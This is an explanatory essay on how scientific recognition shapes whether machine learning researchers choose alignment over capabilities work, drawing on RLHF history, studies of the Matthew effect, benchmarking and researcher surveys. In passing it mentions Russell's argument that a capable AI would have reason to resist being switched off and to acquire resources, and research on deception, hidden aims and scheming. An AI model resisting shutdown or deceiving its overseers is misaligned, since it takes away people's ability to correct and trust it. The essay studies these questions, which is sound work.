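# Making alignment research a high-status path for ambitious AI researchers

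## How recognition steers researchers, and the proposal to use it for alignment

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers misuse (people using a working system to cause harm) and robustness (whether a system stays reliable in conditions it did not encounter in training). Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Alignment and capabilities research require much the same skills, so many machine learning researchers could do either. Which they do depends on pay, interest, who will hire them and what their colleagues admire.

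For most of the history of machine learning, capabilities work earned researchers more prestige among their peers than alignment work of similar quality. Some people who worry about advanced AI want to close or reverse this gap. They would use prizes, selective fellowships, respected conferences and journals, and public credit for individuals' results to make alignment an obvious career choice for ambitious researchers.

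### A method that counts as both

Nobody can steer credit toward alignment work without first deciding what counts as alignment work, and the field's best-known method makes that decision awkward.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This works well for a game with a score but badly for a task like scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write the reward down and a crude attempt may produce a robot that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had the system learn the reward from human judgments instead. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices, on the assumption that a larger difference in predicted reward makes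 the higher-scoring clip more likely to be picked, much as a difference in Elo ratings predicts the winner of a chess game. The system then trained to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a capabilities motive (extending deep reinforcement learning to tasks without a clear score) alongside an alignment motive (the worry that the objectives of AI systems would diverge from human values).

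Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied the method, by then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to the company's language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked answers from the model. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text,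 it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It did not do significantly better on tests of bias, and at first it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. InstructGPT was progress on alignment as Ouyang and colleagues defined it, acting in accordance with the user's intention, and it was also a much better product.

All the leading labs now use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that labs need little persuading to use it, because it includes training for helpfulness and reduces outputs such as insults, which a company wants to avoid whatever its view of catastrophic risk.

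Some researchers have tried to make the distinction explicit. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised feedback, includes a checklist that asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The paper's answer begins with a hope "to increase the capabilities of RLHF", on the grounds that better RLHF would help with hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research. This answer is reasonable, but many capabilities researchers could also give it.

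This makes it hard to decide which work to honour. An alignment prize for the next InstructGPT would reward work that a company had strong commercial reasons to fund anyway, but a prize that excluded everything commercially useful would have ruled out InstructGPT's method, which all the leading labs adopted.

### What science pays in

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described science as an institution that rewards its members mainly with recognition from other scientists. On this view, material rewards mostly reinforce that recognition. Scientists usually earn it through priority, which means making a contribution first. Someone who reaches the same result second gets little recognition, so researchers have a reason to work in areas where they can still be first.

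Scientific credit is not distributed especially fairly. In interviews with Merton's colleague Harriet Zuckerman, Nobel laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for joint work and for discoveries that several people make independently. One laureate recalled a man who told people about his idea for an experiment, but nobody would run it. Others later ran it and won the Nobel Prize, and he is now "a footnote". Merton drew on these interviews and named the pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those without lose even what they have.

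Credit matters so much to a career because it brings other advantages. Honoured scientists get better facilities for their next project. Universities with a record of excellence get more research money, and their reputation attracts the most promising graduate students, whose work then adds to the reputation. Merton called this process cumulative advantage. He cited figures for six American universities that trained 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the doctorates who went on to win Nobel Prizes. These figures may also reflect the best universities picking the best students.

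Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, separated the two using a Dutch programme for recent PhDs. The programme funds every applicant above a cutoff score and nobody below it, so applicants just either side of the line are about equally good and differ mainly in luck. Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the first grant. They also had a 28% chance of becoming a full professor, compared with 19% for narrow losers, but publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff. Part of the funding gap arose because only 40% of narrow losers applied for the next grant up, compared with 59% of narrow winners.

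A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), found a similar pattern. It compared 408 winners of medical research awards with 406 applicants who reached the final stage and lost. The winners brought in more research money afterwards, but there was no overall difference in publications or citations, although women who won were cited more than women who did not. Because the comparison relies on statistical weighting to adjust for factors such as age and past record, it is weaker evidence about causes than the Dutch cutoff. Still, the two studies together suggest that modest early recognition can keep a researcher competing for funding without measurably improving the research, which makes it hard to explain away the effect Merton described as a difference in talent.

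Recognition is also scarce. Any honour with a fixed number of places will exclude people as good as those it admits, and more of them when a field is doing well. Merton called this the 41st chair, after the French Academy, which admits only 40 members and so left out Descartes, Molière and Proust. Large teams, such as the twenty-author team behind the InstructGPT paper, make the problem worse. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) found that the gap between contribution and recognition widens in team science, mostly at the expense of junior researchers who work with established colleagues.

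### Entry, switching and choice of problem

A policy of awarding prestige could change who enters alignment research, who switches into it from an established career elsewhere, and what researchers study while staying in their current jobs. The same honour might not affect these three decisions equally.

Students and recent graduates choosing a first field have the least to lose by choosing alignment. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay that was circulating among alignment researchers by June 2022, lists selling points unrelated to the end of the world: a less crowded field with more chances of a major contribution, good pay, progress without vast computing power, and subfields that suit people who like mathematics. The first appeals to the desire for priority that Merton described. According to the essay, these selling points should attract newcomers, perhaps in large numbers, but not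 the top tier of existing researchers. The essay also includes a guess, not based on data, that making entry 10% easier might double the number of entrants.

Switching is harder for established capabilities researchers, who have a reputation, collaborators and often a team, much of which they can't take with them. *Reshaping the AI Industry* treats career incentives as a supplement to persuasion in these cases, arguing that someone who has been persuaded to leave a line of work should have a good offer waiting. Recruiting such people is attractive because research output is concentrated. *Success in Science* (2026) cites earlier European findings that 10% of scientists produce about half of all publications. A few well-chosen recruits could therefore matter more than a large number of average ones.

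Prestige may most strongly affect which problems researchers choose, though this is harder to observe than a job change. The laureates Zuckerman interviewed said that a sense of which problems were important counted most in their work, and that they had typically learned it while training near eminent scientists. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young researchers under other Nobel winners. If young researchers learn this sense from the scientists they train with, a few admired researchers who treat alignment as a deep problem could influence more students than a prize would.

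*Reshaping the AI Industry* uses a rough ratio of 49 researchers on other topics to one on safety. At that ratio, if every researcher gave 2% more of their time to alignment, the hours spent on it would double, though according to the essay, progress would not. In a group of fifty researchers with those proportions, moving one from capabilities to alignment would double alignment effort and reduce capabilities effort by about 2%. If progress in a field depends on proportional changes in effort, which is a common but unproven assumption, nearly all the benefit would come from the extra alignment work rather than from slowing capabilities. It would then hardly matter whether the recruit came from an AI company or a physics department.

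### The proposal and what it assumes

The most sweeping version of the idea came from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Advocates of the idea wanted to use one-to-one conversations, mentoring and social standing to move capabilities researchers into safety on a huge scale, until somebody solved the alignment problem. They compared capabilities research to selling fossil fuels, which profits the seller while everyone else bears the damage. Oil jobs pay well but earn little admiration, and the advocates hoped safety work would gain a similarly lasting advantage in prestige over capabilities work, above all in Silicon Valley. Prestige appealed to them partly because they expected to lose a bidding war against rich AI companies. However, oil companies still find engineers, so low prestige alone evidently does not stop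 an industry from hiring.

Others in the movement thought the plan was unworkable and possibly harmful. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019, and several prominent researchers had already spent many hours on arguments about AI risk without being persuaded. Safety research had too few mentors to take on many newcomers. An organised campaign to convert researchers one at a time might also seem creepy to its targets and make them more dismissive. The critics did not object to smaller efforts to make safety work respected, some of which were already under way.

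Concern about AI risk might not be enough to draw researchers into alignment without some further reward, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher values her own life at $6.5 million, which is in the range economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and sees a 5% chance that her work will lower the probability of a fatal catastrophe by five percentage points. The benefit to her own survival is then worth 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or $16,250. If she spends five years on a $35,000 graduate stipend instead of a $123,000 programming salary, the work costs her $440,000. Altruism can make up the difference, because the catastrophe would kill everyone else too, but few people feel the deaths of billions in proportion to the number. Prestige would give her a further personal reward for the work.

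*Reshaping the AI Industry* applies the same reasoning to the whole field. It argues that machine learning researchers judge a paper mainly by how much it improves some concrete measure of capability, and reward problems that divide neatly into parts and results that make money. Alignment research offered little of this. But the essay also argues that these standards are partly a convention, and that researchers could come to judge the same work differently. It discusses paying leading researchers to spend three months on alignment so that they come to respect its difficulty, but raises the concern that they would solve some easier problem and call it alignment.

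These proposals share three premises: recognition moves researchers' choices, somebody is able to direct it, and the work that wins it is useful.

Decent evidence suggests that recognition affects researchers' careers. The Dutch grants changed who kept applying and who became a professor. But they did not require anyone to change subject, and it is easier to persuade researchers to keep going than to start again in a new subject. Studies of prizes in other sciences come closer to testing whether recognition can get researchers to switch.

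Directing recognition is harder than directing money, because peers grant prestige and a funder can only try to influence them. Merton noted that some awards already offered more money than the Nobel Prize but carried less prestige. He thought the Nobel kept its prestige because it so rarely went to poor work. A new alignment prize has no such record, so its prestige would probably have to come from judges whom machine learning researchers already respect.

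The premise about usefulness looks the weakest of the three. A capabilities result is fairly easy to check, since anyone with access to the system can test whether it does what is claimed. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a piece of research makes a future system safer, and researchers do not fully agree on what alignment would consist of. Because the boundary between alignment and capabilities work is so loose, someone who wants the standing of an alignment researcher and the salary of a capabilities researcher can sincerely believe that a project counts as both. Researchers who lower the risk of catastrophe benefit even if nobody notices, but those who work for standing gain from whatever a prize committee or hiring panel takes to be progress, which in alignment may not be the work that lowers the risk.

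## Why capabilities work carried more prestige before 2023

Capabilities results are easier to check than alignment results, and machine learning researchers have long given most of their admiration to results they can check. Until about 2022, alignment also had a reputation as an odd subject that attracted odd people. That reputation has improved a lot since, but researchers' habit of judging work by scores has changed much less.

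### One number that everybody accepts

A benchmark begins with a task, such as identifying a handwritten digit in a small picture. Its makers collect many examples with the correct answers and split them into a training set and a test set. Researchers can use the training set however they like, but they have to score the finished system on the test set, which it has not seen. The score is usually an average, so a system that misreads 23 of 1,000 test digits has an error rate of 2.3%. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by score, and the best score so far is called the "state of the art".

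According to Trosten, a machine learning researcher at the Norwegian university UiT, most papers on deep learning methods (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) follow the same pattern. The researchers present a new method, test it on a few well-known datasets, report that it beats all earlier methods, and give that result as the reason to publish.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions under which a benchmark score is a good estimate of how a system will do on new examples: nobody used the test examples to build the system, the test examples are independent draws from the same population as the new ones, and there are enough of them. Broader claims, such as that a high score on one collection of photographs means progress on image recognition in general, need extra assumptions.

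Benchmarks spread because DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed to know whether AI research was making progress. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of early AI research, gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system, but computer vision took decades. After many such disappointments and a round of funding cuts, DARPA adopted public datasets and scoring on unseen examples in the late 1980s, and it had enough money and authority to make this the norm.

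In most sciences, recognition comes more slowly. A few referees decide whether a paper appears, and over the following years other scientists learn whether it is useful, weighing its novelty against its cost, robustness and so on. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on interviews with researchers, policy makers and executives, argues that benchmarking replaced much of this process with a quick, unambiguous measure of accuracy. Benchmarking also let the field absorb new people fast, presumably because a newcomer with a top score did not need anyone eminent to vouch for the work. A leaderboard also establishes who was first, and in Merton's account scientists usually earn recognition by being first.

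### ImageNet and AlexNet

The best-known example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recounts that an annual competition based on ImageNet ran from 2010 to 2017. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's top five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with AlexNet, a neural network they built at the University of Toronto. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

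Deep learning had been unfashionable until then. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around it. He thinks researchers began to change their minds only after it did strikingly well on a test most of them already understood, and that acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

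Once minds changed, the rewards came quickly. Google bought the three researchers' start-up a few months after the competition, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new era. That year Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a deep learning conference that soon ranked with the older NeurIPS and ICML as one of the field's top three. Kaiming He, whose network ResNet won the ImageNet competition in 2015, became the field's most cited researcher by one measure. Among the 26,381 people who were first author of a paper at a leading conference between 2016 and 2020, he received 3.5% of the citations to those papers.

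So a group with low standing could win over its critics within a year or two if it beat them at a test they already accepted.

Early alignment researchers had no test like that. Many of them worried about systems far more capable than any that existed, so they could not collect examples to test on, and they disagreed about what a correct answer would look like. They could ask people to judge how a system behaved, but this was slower, more expensive and noisier than counting errors automatically. RLHF probably owed some of its success to producing results that any machine learning researcher could understand, such as contractors preferring InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

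Safety topics that did have tests were more respected. Adversarial robustness, which concerns whether small deliberate changes to an input can fool a system, can be measured by an error rate, like other machine learning problems. By 2022 many researchers thought it a respectable subject, while the words "value alignment" still put them off. This suggests that having tests helped, but robustness may also have been more respected because it sounds less like science fiction.

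Critics doubt that benchmark scores deserved so much prestige. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas over leaderboard gains. It cites evidence that the winning method often depends on which test set people use, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that if only top scores lead to high-status publications, the safest career choice is to improve proven methods a little at a time.

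However, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that rankings from the ImageNet years have held up surprisingly well. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible in every other way, and retrained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order. Exact accuracies do not carry over between datasets, but a researcher who topped ImageNet had usually found a better method and had not just been lucky. This was a problem for alignment because the ranking measured only accuracy.

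### What the most cited papers valued

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied how researchers justified their work in print. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, more than 3,500 sentences, and recorded which qualities each sentence presented as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added new values as they found them, ending with 59. Two people independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time on individual sentences, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

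Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and 4% made a rigorous case for one. Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention possible harms, one mentioned harm in passing and one discussed it.

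Birhane and colleagues also noticed that authors used "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy, so making a system safer without raising its accuracy would not count as improving it.

Birhane and colleagues coded only highly cited papers, so they cannot show that discussing performance made those papers successful. Papers with few citations may have discussed it just as much. Technical papers in other fields may also rarely discuss society, since their readers already know why the subject matters. But young researchers learn what a good paper looks like from the famous ones, and before 2020 hardly any of those treated a system's possible harm as part of the work.

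The same papers show that prestigious work moved closer to industry. The share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The share with an author from one of the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%. The most admired research teams a student could hope to join were increasingly at companies that sold what those teams built.

### Careers made of conference papers

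In 2022 some safety researchers with backgrounds in mainstream machine learning described that field's incentives to other people worried about AI. They wrote that most important results appear at a few conferences, where getting a paper accepted is hard. Graduate students at the best American universities led a median of two such papers in five or six years. Those who became professors at top universities usually had at least eight by the time they graduated.

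Citations were far more unequal. Of the papers that a dozen leading conferences published in 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of all citations and the bottom half received 2.8%. The safety researchers attributed part of this to the Matthew effect. They also thought that researchers differed greatly in research ability, and found that those with many citations in one period tended to have many in the next.

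Peer review added a good deal of luck. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees. Each committee rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected if decisions were random. Some reviewers regarded a state-of-the-art score as a noteworthy or even necessary contribution, so a paper that had one probably stood a better chance of acceptance. A student who needed eight acceptances therefore took a serious risk by choosing a subject in which no paper could have a state-of-the-art score.

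Safety researchers counted the papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and found that about 2% concerned safety. They wanted more than 30%. Their main advice was to begin work on any new problem by defining a good metric, because machine learning researchers are very good at improving a number once they agree that it matters. Following this advice would bring alignment into the existing prestige system without changing it. But it depends on finding a metric that improves only when systems become safer, and nobody had one for much of alignment.

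### A fringe subject

Alignment research also had a bad reputation, which made the prestige gap worse. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* because opinion seemed so divided between people who worried about superintelligent AI and people who ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

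In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion.

AI researchers had particular reasons to be wary of arguments about AI risk. Their predecessors had promised human-level machines, failed to deliver them and lost their funding, so for years afterwards serious researchers did not talk about human-level AI. Discussing its dangers required treating it as possible. A less creditable reason was that capabilities researchers who accepted the argument about risk would have had to live with some guilt or give up a successful line of work.

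Surveys from the time give a more complicated picture. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. Several questions were about an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell argued that a very capable system could do great damage if its objective did not quite match human values. It might push whatever the objective leaves out to extremes, and it would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

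Seventy percent of respondents thought this pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 5% put it among the most important in the field. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

AI Impacts, which ran the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), saw "broad support" in the results for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. Nearly half of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had, and only about one in nine wanted less. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) later found that a strong majority of 524 researchers also wanted it to have more priority. These findings are easier to reconcile with the memories of contempt if the two questions about Russell's argument are separated. People can think a problem is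 important and still think a colleague who works on it is wasting a career. Ng's joke fits this pattern too, because overpopulation on Mars could be a real problem one day.

The survey may also have somewhat underrepresented eminent researchers. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for a random sample of those who did not respond. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but they matter for prestige because eminent researchers do more than others to decide what a field admires.

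In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a sceptic who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the main American AI society on when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had asked about timing and drawn a conclusion about danger. Russell, one of the best-known people raising the alarm, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll.

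### Whose arguments researchers liked

If status affected how ML researchers received the case for alignment, they should have found the same argument more persuasive when it came from a fellow ML researcher. A small 2022 study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, offers some evidence on this but doesn't settle it. Gates and Burns recruited 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. The participants read or watched eight introductions to AI safety in a fixed order, with the authors' names attached. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

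Blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ranked highest. An essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems will seek power ranked last. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, and people in that movement thought highly of both pieces. The participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

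One reader suspected that these complaints were really about status, and that people call an idea deep when they respect the person it comes from and speculative when it comes from a stranger. The reader proposed rerunning the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to test this. Nobody can tell from the existing ratings whether status mattered, because the well-liked authors also wrote about different topics in a different style. Gates's own talk came second although Gates was not an AI researcher, which is some evidence against the status explanation. But the talk reported interviews with about 100 AI researchers, so the audience was partly hearing the views of its peers.

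Other readers, in the discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, objected that researchers may have liked Steinhardt's posts because there was little in them to disagree with, since they hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about human extinction. The study also did not measure whether any of the materials changed participants' minds. The liking scores for first and second place, 5.7 and 5.4, were too close to mean much, given a standard error of 0.2 on each. The contrast between the top and bottom of the list is more believable, and suggests that much of the material alignment advocates were proudest of did not impress the researchers they hoped to recruit.

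### Whether the low standing was deserved

Those researchers may have had a point. Much early alignment work was vague by the standards of machine learning, and its authors seldom submitted it to anyone who would have criticized it for that. Many of them published on LessWrong, an internet forum. Transformer reports that some influential claims there about how future AIs would behave had little to support them. Krueger wrote on the forum in 2023 that such claims led some established academics to conclude that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most confident. He had also asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. They typically answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

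Those answers make it hard to blame academics for withholding admiration. In 2022, some safety researchers inside machine learning also complained that their own community had produced few strong papers relative to the amount of criticism it made.

Sceptics could also argue that technical work on alignment was premature. Deep learning made most earlier methods in computer vision and language processing obsolete, and it would probably have done the same to alignment techniques from the late 2000s, so a researcher who passed over such work in 2009 may have lost very little. But people trained in the field would have remained useful after their techniques became obsolete. A few more professors interested in safety in 2009 could have trained many of the students the field was short of by 2022, and low prestige helped to prevent that.

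Alignment's low standing was often a fair judgment of the early papers but a less fair one of the problem, and many of the people who made it did not know the subject well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts still had limited exposure to safety ideas. The belief that the danger was too remote to work on also depended on forecasts. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 what people who worried about AI misunderstood, the most common answer was how far away human-level AI was at the current rate of progress. Respondents to the same survey expected it to take about ten years for AI to write a high-school history essay that would get a good grade, but ChatGPT could do it after a little over six.

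## How the balance has changed since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Since then, alignment has gained famous advocates, a larger share of the papers at leading conferences, and much new funding. It is harder to tell whether it has caught up with capabilities research in prestige, because that field was also growing very fast.

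### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Few people had more standing with capabilities researchers.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google, where he had worked for a decade, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said recent language models had convinced him that machines might become more intelligent than people much sooner than he had expected. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included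 Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing took little effort and did not oblige anyone to change their research, but afterwards it was much harder to claim that only outsiders worried about extinction.

Bengio also changed what he worked on, founding LawZero, a non-profit that is developing a system it calls Scientist AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced a grant to LawZero, describes two components that communicate in ordinary language. One proposes hypotheses and the other checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to try to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

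Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments asked for in 2023 to review the evidence on AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 90 contributors, including Hinton, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that people should think of AI as a normal technology. So Bengio could bring at least some sceptics into a project about AI risk, though contributing to a report is a much smaller commitment than changing one's research.

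Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for early work on neural networks. In his speech at the Nobel banquet he called for urgent research on how to keep control of AI systems more intelligent than people. The prize was not for safety research, but it gave Hinton a larger audience for the subject. His career may be less encouraging to students, because he and Bengio both earned their standing with capabilities research and turned to safety afterwards. Their careers are good evidence that famous researchers can work on safety without losing their standing, but not that safety work makes anyone famous.

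LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, publicly disagreed with both of them, so a researcher who wanted to ignore alignment could still cite a Turing Award winner. LeCun argued that language models were too limited to lead to human-level intelligence, and that working on its safety now was like trying to make jet engines safe before they were invented.

Hinton's support also drew criticism from researchers who study discrimination. When *Rolling Stone* asked him about the risks of language models that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had described, he answered that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes this as an example of a field that does not regard harm to Black people as catastrophic. The remark could lower alignment's standing among these researchers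 even if it raised it among others.

### Separating their effect from ChatGPT's

There is little direct evidence that Hinton or Bengio moved other researchers into alignment. Nobody seems to have asked a large number of people who switched why and when they did, which would provide good evidence.

The effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and the CAIS statement are hard to separate because all four came within six months. A conference paper usually appears many months after work on it began, so an increase in safety papers in 2024 could be a response to any of these events. They also influenced one another. Progress in language models alarmed Hinton, so any effect he had on his colleagues was partly an indirect effect of the models.

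ChatGPT could also have increased safety research without help from anyone famous. Early alignment researchers had nothing to test, but after 2022 anyone with an internet connection could find a capable system doing something its developers did not want, measure how often it happened and publish the result. Companies also had a new product whose mistakes embarrassed them.

The topics researchers chose fit this explanation better than one based on Hinton's warnings. Silva identified 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, and only 28 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. But this is weak evidence, because someone who took up safety research after hearing Hinton might well choose a more general topic, such as understanding a model's internal workings.

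### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys are more useful here because AI Impacts ran one just before ChatGPT's release and another a year after it. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority was nearly half in 2016, 69% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in the autumn of 2023. So the large increase came before ChatGPT, and the share barely changed over the period that included ChatGPT, Hinton's resignation and the CAIS statement. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 survey went to authors from a wider range of conferences and journals. Researchers who already wanted more safety research might also have become more willing to do some, which the survey question would not measure.

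The surveys also repeated the questions about Russell's argument that slightly mistaken objectives could be dangerous. The share of respondents who thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. But respondents in 2023 still did not generally think working on this problem was more valuable than working on others in AI. That question comes closest to measuring the prestige gap, and the answers suggest that many researchers had come to respect the problem without concluding that their colleagues should drop other work for it.

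TIME's profile of Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reported that researchers in the 2023 survey "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research. But about 30% of them did not want to give it more priority than it already had.

The newest large survey is less encouraging. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, more than a year after the CAIS statement, and analysed 4,260 responses. The team read the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted them into categories.

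Only 3% of answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). More respondents named hype about AI (5.1%) than existential risk. In a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

This seems to conflict with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues blame the earlier survey, objecting that it treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, was run by an organisation focused on existential risk, and hid how uncertain and varied researchers' views were by asking for probabilities.

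But both results could be right, because a question that allows only one answer makes a common second worry look rare. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of more misinformation might reasonably name misinformation as the main worry. The low figure still matters for recruitment, because researchers also have to choose one problem over the rest.

The 2024 survey reached a wider group than AI Impacts did, including scientists who only apply AI tools in their own fields and social scientists who study AI. Fewer than one in twelve invitees completed it. The survey cannot show whether concern about alignment was rising or falling, because nobody had asked researchers the same question before 2023.

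Two other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues discuss found researchers' views to be between alarm and indifference. In one, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share who were simply positive. In the other, 77% of 475 members of the main American AI society prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing human-level AI directly. Researchers with these views could have had a good deal of respect for safety work, but neither survey measured this.

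AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Grace said in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, replying to a forum user who had asked for recent evidence (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). AI systems have become much more capable since 2024, so opinions from that year may already be a poor guide to what researchers think now.

Many students were not persuaded either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the CAIS statement. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it. However, the Harvard survey included students of any subject, and the few who might become AI researchers could have answered differently.

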